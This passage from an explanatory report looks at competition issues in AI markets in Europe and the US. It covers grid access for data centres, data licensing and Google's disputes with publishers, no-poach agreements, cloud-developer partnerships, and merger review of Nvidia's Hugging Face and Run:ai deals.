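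These totals understate the problem for a company that wants to build a data centre. Electricity has to reach a particular site, and data centres tend to cluster near customers and good network connections. Cousin (2026) reports in *French Competition Authority's New Thinking On How The Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence* that a new grid connection in a congested area can take five to seven years, by which time an accelerator may be obsolete. A company that already has a large connection can replace its chips with newer ones on the same site, while a newcomer has to wait or rent space from a company that is already connected.

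The Autorité is concerned that large companies may reserve more land and grid capacity than they need. Suppose a region can connect another 1,000 megawatts, and one company reserves 600 for six projects of 100 megawatts each, expecting to build only two. Its competitors can then share only 400 megawatts, although the two projects will leave 800 available. Applying for six may be a sensible precaution if the company does not know which project will get planning permission first, but it has the same effect on competitors in the queue as a deliberate attempt to harm them.

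Berkani said that over-reservation is a major risk to competition but not necessarily an anticompetitive practice legally, because that would require a dominant company. The remedy is therefore mainly a matter for regulators. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, and the energy regulator CRE are introducing checks that an applicant controls the land before it can reserve capacity, and further checks that its project is moving forward. These measures seem well aimed, because a queue ordered by date favours companies that can afford to file many applications early. Removing stalled projects helps smaller builders without requiring anyone to prove an abuse.

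Long-term contracts raise a different concern. In a power purchase agreement, a buyer commits to take electricity from a producer at an agreed price for many years, often ten or more. Producers prefer large buyers with good credit because they are likely to be able to pay for the whole term. The Autorité warned that big digital companies could secure preferential deals, and that established energy suppliers could discriminate between customers.

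The advantage of lower electricity prices may be small compared with the cost of chips. A data centre with a constant load of 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If a large company pays €50 per megawatt-hour and a smaller competitor pays €80, the competitor's annual bill is about €26 million higher. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the same data centre could hold about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At €35,000 each, these would cost about €2.45 billion, or €490 million a year over five years, so the difference in the electricity bill is about 5% of the annual cost of the chips. That difference would hurt a company with thin margins, but waiting several years for a grid connection would hurt far more. Electricity prices matter most to operators that rent out space and power to customers who bring their own chips, because electricity is a much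 larger share of these operators' costs.

The effect of a long contract on competitors also depends on where the electricity comes from. A contract adds to supply if it pays for a new wind farm or power station that nobody would otherwise have built, but one that takes the output of an existing plant leaves less for other buyers, at least until more capacity is built. A producer bears less risk when a buyer commits to fifteen years, so charging that buyer a lower price is not in itself discrimination. An authority would have a better case if a dominant supplier refused the same terms to a smaller buyer, or a group of smaller buyers, offering the same commitment and guarantees.

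As with chips, many of the complaints about electricity will probably be about plain scarcity. At the parliamentary hearing, Chatelain suggested that data centres in Europe might eventually need more power than all of France's nuclear plants can produce. If that happened, fining a company would not get others connected to the grid, and governments would have to speed up planning permission and the building of grids and power stations. Competition law could still help if a dominant company were holding capacity it did not intend to use.

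Developers can also reduce their electricity use. The Autorité uses the term "frugal AI" for systems designed to consume fewer resources, and thinks companies could come to compete on frugality. A small developer with an efficient model would need fewer chips and a smaller grid connection. But customers need reliable figures to tell which systems are more frugal. The Autorité warned about unsupported environmental claims and dominant companies that refuse to disclose their consumption. It supports national, European and international standards for measuring AI's environmental footprint, provided that the companies helping to write them do not use the process to keep competitors out.

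## Data and skilled staff

Data is what economists call a non-rival good, because any number of developers can learn from the same text. By contrast, a chip that is training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, and two data centres cannot use the same megawatt. Competitors rarely use up the data a developer needs. More often, somebody has withheld it, or the law protects the people who wrote it or appear in it.

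Developers use data to build a model and to run it. Training sets the model's parameters, and fine-tuning trains it further for a particular task. In grounding, the system looks up current information when a user asks a question and bases its answer on what it finds.

### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Can several developers use it at once? | Who can withhold it | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
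| Public web text | Yes | Websites, by blocking crawlers | Other sites, public archives, licences |
| Licensed content | Yes, unless the licence is exclusive | Publishers and other rights holders | Similar content from another owner |
| Data from a firm's own users | Yes, but the firm usually keeps it private | The firm; privacy law also limits sharing | The developer's own users, if it can attract enough |
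| Synthetic data, which a model generates | Yes | The model's owner, through its terms of use | Output from another model, or human work |

Some developers can collect more public web text than others. They collect it with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) summarises a European Commission finding that many large sites admit only a few crawlers, to save bandwidth. Nearly all of them admit Google's because they need to appear in its search results. A new developer may therefore be unable to collect pages that Google can.

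Governments can increase the supply of data by publishing their own. France's contribution to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) cites Doctrine, a start-up founded in 2016 that built legal research and drafting tools on published court decisions and now competes with the traditional legal publishers. Open data helps less in banking and retail, where the useful records are private. The supermarket chain Carrefour has data on 10 billion transactions, and a newcomer cannot buy a similar record or collect one quickly.

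Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, because the developer can throw away the wrong answers. It is a poor substitute for news, since a model can't generate a report of something it has no information about.

Developers can usually replace licensed content when several publishers cover the same subject. The risk to newcomers comes from exclusive licences. Suppose a publisher owns the best archive of legal commentary. An established developer would earn €20 million a year from an AI legal assistant if it alone had the archive, but €11 million if a newcomer had it too. The newcomer would earn €5 million. The established developer would pay up to €9 million extra for exclusivity, while the newcomer could pay at most €5 million for access, so the publisher can earn more by licensing the archive only to the established developer.

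In general, the established developer can outbid the newcomer if *M* > *D* + *N*, where *M* is its profit with exclusivity, and *D* and *N* are its own and the newcomer's profits without it. This is often true, because competition between the two lowers prices and their combined profit. A newcomer that is outbid has to commission its own commentary or sell a worse product. But if a second archive is nearly as good, exclusivity over the first is worth little. Exclusive licences are not unlawful in themselves, and the extra money may pay for better content. An authority would want to know how much of the usable material the licences cover, how long they last and whether the buyer is dominant.

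### Google and the publishers

A platform that publishers depend on may not need to pay for content. Suppose visitors from Google Search are worth €400,000 a year to a newspaper, and Google's AI summaries of its articles would cost it €100,000 a year in lost visits. If the newspaper can refuse the summaries only by leaving the search engine, it will accept them without payment. A rival developer whose summaries did the same damage, but had no search traffic to offer, would have to pay the newspaper at least €100,000 a year.

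The Autorité de la concurrence penalised Google for a link of this kind in March 2024. Its *Related rights* explains that the €250 million fine was for breaking commitments Google had made in June 2022 on payment for related rights. French law has given press publishers and agencies these rights over digital platforms' use of their articles since 2019.

Google launched its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in France in July 2023. The Autorité found that Google had used press content to train the underlying model and to ground and display Bard's answers, without telling the publishers or the Autorité. Until 28 September 2023, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of Bard had to block all crawling by Google, which also removed them from Search, Discover and Google News. Google then introduced a separate control called Google-Extended.

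The Autorité found only that Google had broken its promises to be transparent and to keep the negotiations from affecting its other dealings with publishers. It left open whether related rights cover AI services at all, so the decision did not make it illegal to train a model on news articles. Many of the breaches had nothing to do with AI. For example, Google used an opaque method to calculate payments and paid nothing to publications below a minimum threshold. AI therefore accounts for only part of the €250 million fine. Google did not contest the facts, which limits the decision's value as a precedent.

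The European Commission's investigation goes further, because it could establish an abuse of dominance. *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, from December 2025, sets out two concerns. The first is that Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, a chatbot-like search tab, without paying publishers appropriately or letting them refuse and still keep access to Search. The second is that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train AI on those videos without payment. YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos at any price, which makes this the clearer case of terms that rivals cannot obtain.

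On 3 June 2026 Britain's CMA imposed its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which lets publishers withhold their content from Google's training, fine-tuning and grounding without a penalty in ordinary search results. Google announced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features the same day, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Turkey's competition board followed with an interim order for news sites on 8 October. *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the order also requires non-discriminatory, value-based terms.

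Opting out of Google's AI answers may help a newspaper less than it seems. Users increasingly see the AI answer first, so a newspaper that withdraws loses its link in the most visible part of the page. If ten newspapers report the same election result and one withdraws, Google can take the facts from the other nine, and readers still get their answer without visiting the one that left. Refusal is a credible threat mainly for a publisher with material nobody else has. Publishers could withdraw together, but an agreed boycott among competitors might itself break competition law.

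In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, with answers due on 28 August, asking among other things whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishing and digital marketing associations complained to the Commission on 29 October. The associations said they had evidence from the French launch but published no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong that evidence is.

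Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press association also asked the Autorité in August to make Google negotiate payment for AI Overviews, as the Autorité had required of Meta in July. The Autorité may have little room to act, because once the Commission opens a case, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to the same practices. It can presumably still enforce the 2022 commitments.

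The Commission appears not to have issued formal charges by early December 2026. It has no deadline for finishing the case, according to the Associated Press's *Google facing a new antitrust probe in Europe* (2025).

### Search data and privacy

Google also holds a record of what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked. The Commission believes this record makes Google's chatbots better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant at finding material on the web. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share such data with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising it. Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, but only one company took a licence, for a small sample. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do instead. The table, based on the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* and PPC Land's account, compares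 the two schemes.

| | Google's own programme | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Main privacy test | At least 30 signed-in users must have typed the identical query within 13 months | No rare terms or very long queries; at least 1,000 users must share the same location, device type and language |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as fresh as Google's own where feasible |
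| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries, depending on the buyer's revenue | The extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, with a further margin in exceptional cases |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer search |

Google's test, which grouped only identically worded queries, removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. If 100 people search for the same rare spare part but each words the query differently, no wording reaches the 30-user threshold. A buyer of the data then learns nothing from those searches, although together they would show which page people found useful. Small search engines need the most help with rare queries because they see so few of them.

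The order covers only search. A chatbot developer may use the data to improve how its product finds pages, but not to train a general-purpose model. The developer must also pass an independent audit before receiving the data. Google must communicate its price by January 2027, so nobody can tell yet how many companies will buy the data.

Google objected that the data would expose users. In April it said that, under the Commission's draft rules, its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named people, including some queries about pregnancy. Google had a commercial reason to object, and it admitted paying several respondents to the public consultation, but the risk is real. The Commission removed some of the riskier details. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* notes that the final order drops the time of each query and the device identifier.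 The remaining protection depends partly on recipients keeping to their contracts.

Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, reminded the Commission in May that the anonymisation covers only the person who typed a query, not the people named in it. The order removes rare terms, including most full names, but names that are searched for often, such as those of famous footballers, stay in the data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies to these people's data, and each company that receives it is responsible for complying.

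### Open access against the rights of authors

The best argument for open access is that sharing data does not use it up, while withholding it keeps competitors out. If every text needed a licence, a company that spends more than €100 billion a year on data centres could easily pay a €50 million bill that could bankrupt a start-up. Companies that collected their text before websites began to block crawlers would also keep a lead that nobody could close. EU copyright law allows some openness by letting developers copy works for data mining if they can lawfully access them and the owner has not reserved its rights.

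Authors answer that somebody has to pay for reporting before anyone can copy it. Websites let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent readers back. Tim Cowen, a lawyer for publishers' groups quoted by DW, accuses Google of having "broken the bargain that underpins the internet". AI developers should worry too, because if summaries replace visits and newsrooms close, chatbots will have less new reporting to base their answers on.

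Competition law cannot decide how much authors should earn. Google's advantage over its rivals would disappear if every developer could use articles free of charge, and would largely disappear if every developer, including Google, had to pay on similar terms. That choice belongs to the politicians who write copyright law. A competition authority can insist that Google not use its ownership of the search engine to get the content on special terms. Payment can compensate an author for an unlicensed article, but nothing can make a disclosed medical search private again, so a stricter rule for personal data seems right.

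### Agreements not to hire

A researcher can usually work for only one developer at a time, whereas many developers can use the same text. Training new researchers takes years, so a newcomer that wants experienced staff mostly has to hire them from competitors.

Two companies that agree not to hire each other's staff act as a cartel of buyers. Their employees lose possible outside offers, so their employers have less reason to raise pay. The European Commission first punished such an agreement in 2025, when it fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo. Mondaq's *Labour markets under pressure* explains that the hiring ban first covered certain groups of employees and later everyone. Both companies admitted their part and settled. The €329 million fine also covered exchanging sensitive information and dividing markets between them, so it is a poor guide to the likely fine for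 a no-hire agreement alone.

A French case is still in dispute. In June 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence fined three engineering and technology consultancies, Alten, Expleo and Bertrandt, a total of €29.5 million, according to its *No-poach practices* (2025). A fourth, Ausy, had reported the conduct in 2018 and paid nothing. Under a gentlemen's agreement from 2007 to 2016, Alten and Ausy promised not to approach each other's employees, not to hire business managers who applied on their own initiative, and to consult each other about planned moves. The Autorité judged the agreement unlawful by object, meaning its purpose was harmful enough that the authority did not have to prove its effects.

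The Autorité was more lenient with clauses in partnership contracts that stop each partner from soliciting the other's staff. It found that the clauses it examined did not have an anticompetitive purpose, and it found no proof that they had harmed competition. The distinction makes sense because a company that sends engineers to work on a joint project risks losing them to its partner, and may refuse to cooperate without some protection. But World Law Group's *No-Poach Agreements* warns that a clause that is too broad or lasts too long could still be unlawful. These limits matter to AI developers because they often work closely with their cloud providers.

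Alten, Expleo and Bertrandt have appealed to the Paris Court of Appeal (Comte, 2025, *Alten, Expleo, Bertrandt appeal French fine on no-poaching*). Romania's competition council fined eight companies, including local companies of the same three groups, a total of 163.7 million lei (Stiripesurse, *Competition Council sanctions 8 companies with 163.7M lei over anti-competitive practices*). Carmaker Dacia and the engineering company of its parent, Renault, owed more than three-quarters of that sum.

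### Non-compete clauses and team hiring

In a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. Such a clause can slow a newcomer's hiring as much as a no-hire agreement does, but competition law in Europe seldom applies to it, because the European ban on anticompetitive agreements covers agreements between businesses and an ordinary employee is not a business. Labour and contract law limit these clauses instead. French courts, for example, require the employer to pay the former employee while the clause applies. Self-employed workers count as businesses, and the Autorité says in its latest annual report that in 2026 it penalised practices restricting their mobility.

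In the United States, the FTC tried to ban most non-compete clauses in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. State law therefore still determines whether the clauses are enforceable. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, enforces almost none of them. British courts enforce reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some researchers in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. Much of what a researcher knows about unreleased models may be out of date by the end of that year.

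The best-known researchers can move between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apple, with some pay packages reportedly above $100 million. Such bidding makes it unlikely that these companies had secretly agreed not to hire each other's staff. But few start-ups can match such offers, so free movement may concentrate talent at the richest companies. These examples also involve only a small number of people. An engineer whose visa depends on one employer, or who would forfeit shares by leaving, may be much less free to move.

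Sometimes a large company hires most of a start-up's team at once, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI in 2024. The start-up may remain a legal entity but lose its ability to compete. The ban on no-hire agreements does not prevent these deals, because it protects employees' chance to accept a better offer, and here they accept one. In theory, a dominant company could commit an abuse by hiring people only to keep them from a rival, but it can nearly always point to work that it needs them to do. Authorities have therefore looked at team hiring mostly as a possible way to avoid merger review.

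## Acquisitions, minority stakes and partnerships

Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024 without buying any shares in the company. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection carried on as a smaller company with a different business. Britain's CMA still considered the deal a merger, because the team and its know-how together made up a business, but cleared it.

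Hiring a team is one of several ways to gain influence over an AI developer without buying it. An investor can take a minority stake. A cloud provider can pay for its stake partly in computing credits, and the developer may also agree to use only that provider or to give it a portion of revenue.

Such terms can weaken competition even if the investor doesn't control the partner. Suppose a cloud provider earns $10 a month from each user of its own AI assistant. It also receives 20% of a partner's revenue, or $4 a month from each user who pays the partner $20. When the partner wins a user from the provider, the provider loses $6 a month instead of $10, so it has less reason to compete for that user. The OECD's *Résumé de la table ronde sur la concurrence* (2026) records a similar concern that minority stakes may weaken competition or affect who gets access to inputs.

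A company can also lose its neutrality when a competitor of its customers buys a stake in it. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, reportedly cut back their work with it soon afterwards. Their orders would have shown a company part-owned by a competitor what they were training their models to do. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal cite this deal, and Google's $2.4 billion hiring of executives from the coding start-up Windsurf, in a letter to the US authorities about "reverse acqui-hires". In these deals, a buyer hires a company's team without acquiring the company.

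### When an arrangement counts as a merger

EU and French merger law both require control, meaning decisive influence over a company's strategy. A 20% stake with a veto over the budget can give control, while a 40% stake may not if one other shareholder owns the rest. The British test is easier to meet, because it requires only material influence over the company's policy. In the United States, the Clayton Act covers any purchase of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer gains no influence.

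| Arrangement | EU and France | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | A merger if it gives decisive influence | A merger if it gives material influence, sometimes at 15% or less | Covered, but purely passive stakes of up to 10% usually need no filing |
| Exclusive supply | Normally just a contract | Can add to material influence | Normally just a contract |
| Computing credits or revenue share | Not a merger alone | Can add to material influence | Not a merger alone; credits exchanged for shares count as a purchase of shares |
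| Team hire with a licence | A merger if staff and technology amount to a business | The same | Can count as a purchase of assets, especially if the licence is exclusive |

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI shows how a partnership can avoid review under these tests. In March 2025, after more than a year of work, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. The European Commission had already found no lasting change of control. On the CMA's reasoning, the time to examine the partnership was 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory with hardly any revenue and few people would have seen a reason to do so.

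In the United States, the dispute is about Nvidia's licence-and-hire deal with Groq. The licence is non-exclusive, and such licences normally require no merger filing. In March 2026, Senators Warren and Blumenthal asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether the company had chosen this structure to get around antitrust law (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt to*, 2026). The government can still challenge a deal as unlawful later if no filing was made, but the authorities learn of the deal only when the public does, and without the documents and waiting period that a filing brings.

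### Partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers

The most detailed evidence on what these partnerships contain comes from a market study by the FTC. In January 2024 the agency ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information, and its staff published their report a year later. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google have with Anthropic.

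The staff found that, besides equity, the cloud providers had received varying combinations of rights to a share of the developer's revenue, consultation on important decisions and some exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's own cloud services. In return they got computing power, often at a discount. The partners also exchanged sensitive technical and business information.

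The report warned that other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, that partner developers might find it harder to change cloud provider, and that the cloud providers might learn things about AI development that their competitors could not. The staff had read the contracts, so their account of the terms is reliable. Their evidence about harm is much weaker, because all three partnerships involved developers that had found a backer, and any harm to other developers would show up mainly among those without one.

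The partnerships have since become less exclusive. Within days of the report, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised. The reorganisation left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A week later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November 2025 Anthropic, already backed by Amazon and Google, agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

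This partly addresses the FTC staff's concern, because a developer with three cloud providers can bargain with each of them. But it also means the same few suppliers now have stakes in competing developers. Microsoft and Nvidia each profit when either OpenAI or Anthropic does well. A new developer without such a backer may be no better off than before.

The argument for these partnerships is that they pay for computing power a young developer could not otherwise buy. When Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, few banks would have lent that much to a laboratory with no product. A cloud provider can also take the risk more cheaply than an ordinary investor. If it invests $1 billion and the developer has to spend $800 million of that on services that cost the provider $400 million to supply, the provider pays a net $600 million for shares that would have cost a pension fund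 $1 billion. It can therefore afford to offer the developer better terms, at least while it has spare capacity it could not have sold to others.

The results so far support this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic now lead the market for AI agents along with Google, and both compete with their own investors' products. Without the partnerships, Google and Microsoft might well have held most of that market. But the benefit does not depend on every term in the contracts. A provider needs some assurance that it will earn its money back, which can justify a spending commitment, but it is harder to see why the provider needs a say in the developer's other partnerships. The argument is also weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic today than it was in 2019 or 2023, because both can now raise money from many investors.

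### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish AI models and data for others to download. Three French entrepreneurs founded the company, which has its headquarters in New York. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12,930,300,000. The figure looks like a joke, since 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's number in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

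According to NVIDIA's announcement, Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion would go into shares to retain staff, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, so it evidently wants something other than that revenue. Euronews (2026) suggests it is buying a direct relationship with the developers who decide what gets built. Hugging Face had stayed largely neutral between chipmakers and cloud providers, which is part of why so many developers use it.

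The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" (Reuters, quoted by Stan) and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. Bologa describes a related fear that developers who come for the models would become tied to Nvidia's chips through CUDA.

Nvidia could not easily shut rivals out altogether. Anyone can copy an open model and host it elsewhere, so Hugging Face is not a key input in the way a scarce chip is. Moving its 18 million users to another site would be much harder, because each wants to be where the others publish. Nvidia could take advantage of that without blocking anyone, for instance by making its own chips the default when a user runs a model, or by fixing faults on AMD's chips more slowly.

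The earlier foreclosure arithmetic suggests that Nvidia would have a reason to favour its own chips on Hugging Face. If an accelerator sells for $40,000 at a 75% gross margin, the gross profit on 5,000 extra chips a year would match Hugging Face's annual revenue. Those chips would be less than 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a single quarter. But obvious bias would drive developers away and destroy much of the value of a platform that Nvidia had paid nearly $13 billion for. Slight favouritism that few users notice is therefore a more realistic concern than open exclusion.

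Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models from every developer, that users will be free to choose their cloud provider and chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will become the central issue in the American and European reviews. The promise rules out compulsion but barely covers defaults, rankings or the speed of technical support. It is also only a public statement, though an authority that approved the deal on conditions could make it binding, with a deadline for supporting competitors' new chips and an independent trustee to check compliance.

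Ten civil-society organisations have urged European competition authorities to investigate. In a letter that Bologa quotes, they warn that Europe could replace dependence on other people's models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. They also appeal to Europe's strategic autonomy, which may be a good reason for governments to worry. But a merger review has to rest on harm to competition, and the warning about steering developers towards one maker's chips is much closer to describing such harm.

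The American questions are part of the wider inquiry into Nvidia's conduct. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍) reports that the department has also examined Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software divides work among AI chips, and SchedMD, whose scheduling software runs on many supercomputers. Officials are exploring whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its network equipment and Groq processors. Nvidia is also in talks with Reflection AI, a developer of open models, about a takeover or a larger investment. Together, these deals would place Nvidia at several of the steps between its chips and the people who use them, even if each deal might look harmless alone.

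On the day of the Paris summit, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and no authority had approved or blocked it.

### Which authorities can review the deal

Hugging Face earns about €130 million a year worldwide, at $1.15 to the euro. The main EU test requires at least two of the companies to each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU, so Hugging Face would fail it even if all its customers were in the EU. A second EU test lowers the figure to €100 million, but Hugging Face would need to earn more than three-quarters of its revenue in the EU to reach it, and would then have to meet further conditions in three countries.

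| Jurisdiction | Main trigger | Does the deal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two firms above €250 million each in the EU | No |
| France, until September 2026 | Combined worldwide turnover above €150 million, and at least two firms above €50 million each in France | Almost certainly not, and the thresholds are now higher |
| Germany | Price above €400 million and substantial activity in Germany, with lower turnover tests for the buyer | Probably |
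| United Kingdom | Among other tests, one firm with a 33% share of supply and £350 million of UK turnover, and a target with a UK connection | Probably |
| United States | Value above roughly $130 million, with some exemptions | Yes |

In 2017, Germany added a test based on price to catch deals that turnover tests miss. Austria has a similar test with a threshold of €200 million. A platform's free users can count as activity in the country, which matters when most of its users don't pay.

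A national review can also lead to one by the European Commission. Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a member state may ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens competition within that state's territory. Germany or Austria could make such a request if the deal met its national test for review, as could a country with a call-in power, which lets an authority demand a review of a particular deal below its normal thresholds. Bologa writes that European regulators are scrutinising Nvidia's pledge, but none appears to have opened a formal review.

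### The Run:ai case

Nvidia is challenging in court the use of call-in powers over its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. It agreed to buy the company in 2024 for $700 million, according to Verdict. Run:ai had negligible revenue, so the deal fell below both the EU and the Italian merger thresholds. Italy's competition authority called it in and referred it to the European Commission.

A few weeks earlier, in September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice had restricted such referrals, ruling that the Commission could not take cases from countries that had no power to review them themselves. The Commission had taken such a case when it blocked the gene-sequencing company Illumina from keeping Grail, a developer of cancer tests. According to the law firm Weil, the Commission then turned to countries with call-in powers, because they could at least claim jurisdiction of their own.

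On 31 October 2024, the Commission accepted Italy's request to review NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai. In December it approved the deal without conditions, finding no competition concerns in Europe, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. The Open Markets Institute's *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition* argued that reliance on one supplier was already a serious risk and that the Commission should have investigated in depth.

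Nvidia sued even though the Commission had approved its deal, and a victory would not undo that approval. It wants to establish that the Commission had no right to review the deal. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) sets out Nvidia's arguments that Italy's power is too loosely defined and discretionary to support a referral after the Illumina judgment, and that Italy made its request too late.

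Companies need to know in advance who will review a deal. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the Court wanted them to be able to find this out "quickly and easily", which is difficult if an authority can decide case by case. The Commission answers that the countries in the Illumina case had no jurisdiction, whereas Italy had jurisdiction under its own law. At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the Italian decision in Italy's courts, according to *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026). That question points to a weakness in Nvidia's case, though judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings.

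*Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025) reports that France, Italy and seven other countries support the Commission, while the technology lobby Chamber of Progress supports Nvidia. The case, T-15/25, is before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, though some accounts wrongly place it before the Court of Justice. The ruling is due on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can appeal on points of law.

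If Nvidia wins on its first argument, national authorities could still call deals in but could no longer refer them to the Commission. In *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026), Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority predicts that several countries would then review the same deal at different times. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another twelve expect to get them, which would bring the total to 21 of 27. Companies might also notify many authorities as a precaution, according to a Wolters Kluwer article. A ruling in favour of legal certainty could therefore expose companies to more reviews and reduce certainty overall. If Nvidia wins only on timing, the Commission would mostly have to make sure that countries refer deals sooner.

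The ruling would probably not end European scrutiny of Hugging Face. A German or Austrian review would rest on a fixed price threshold, so Nvidia's objection to discretionary powers would not apply to it. Gray also said that, apart from Italy, nearly every country with a call-in power had used it only once, so the burden on companies has been light.

### France's thresholds and smaller deals

France raised its turnover thresholds for merger approval in September 2026. The government's original 2024 bill had proposed thresholds of €250 million worldwide and €80 million in France for most sectors. Fewer routine deals now need approval, but Option Finance's *Benoît Cœuré* warns that companies can now face checks after a deal has closed.

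One way for the Autorité to reach smaller deals is a call-in power, which only parliament can grant. After a public consultation in 2025, the Autorité supported such a power, with limits so that companies could tell in advance which deals it might cover. Ireland made a similar exchange, pairing a call-in power with higher thresholds for review. Gray expected the higher thresholds to remove about half of the roughly 100 deals that the Irish authority reviews each year, and he called the combination "pro-business" because it lets officials concentrate on deals that might do harm.

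The other way is to use the ban on abuse of dominance. In 2023 the Court of Justice confirmed in *Towercast* that an authority can apply this ban to a takeover that no one reviewed beforehand. The Autorité applied the ban in November 2025 to Doctolib, which runs France's leading website for medical appointments. It found that Doctolib had bought its main competitor, MonDocteur, in 2018 to remove it from the market. Only €50,000 of the fine of nearly €4.7 million was for the purchase, because the law had been unclear at the time.

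The Autorité is revising how it assesses mergers to give more weight to their possible economic benefits. Cœuré has urged companies to document those benefits from the first phase of a review. For an AI partnership, that could mean showing how much computing power the developer would get and why it could not get that power on less restrictive terms.

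## Whether authorities should act before harm is proved

No G7 authority appears to have finished a case proving that a supplier of AI chips or cloud services illegally shut out a developer, so for now authorities have to decide how far to act on a risk of harm. Bologa describes two camps. Hawks think governments left the internet alone for too long and let a few companies monopolise important markets, and they see the same thing starting in AI. Doves fear that antitrust scrutiny would slow the technology and its adoption.

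Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, shares the concern of those who want early action, but she would rely on existing law. In an October 2026 essay, she argued that AI could combine nearly every classic antitrust problem, and gave the example of a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products through lower prices or better access to computing power. *Keep AI Open* (Welborn 2026) reproduces her view that antitrust officials should mostly treat AI like any other technology and examine it quietly, one case at a time.

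Acting before anyone has proved harm would go further than this. The argument for it has five premises:

- A few companies control the key inputs.
- Their control will last.
- It will harm the people and businesses that use AI.
- Later remedies will come too late to repair the harm.
- Authorities can act now without doing more damage than they prevent.

### How concentrated the inputs are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Under the American agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Nvidia has at least 70% of AI accelerator sales, which alone adds at least 4,900 to that market's index.

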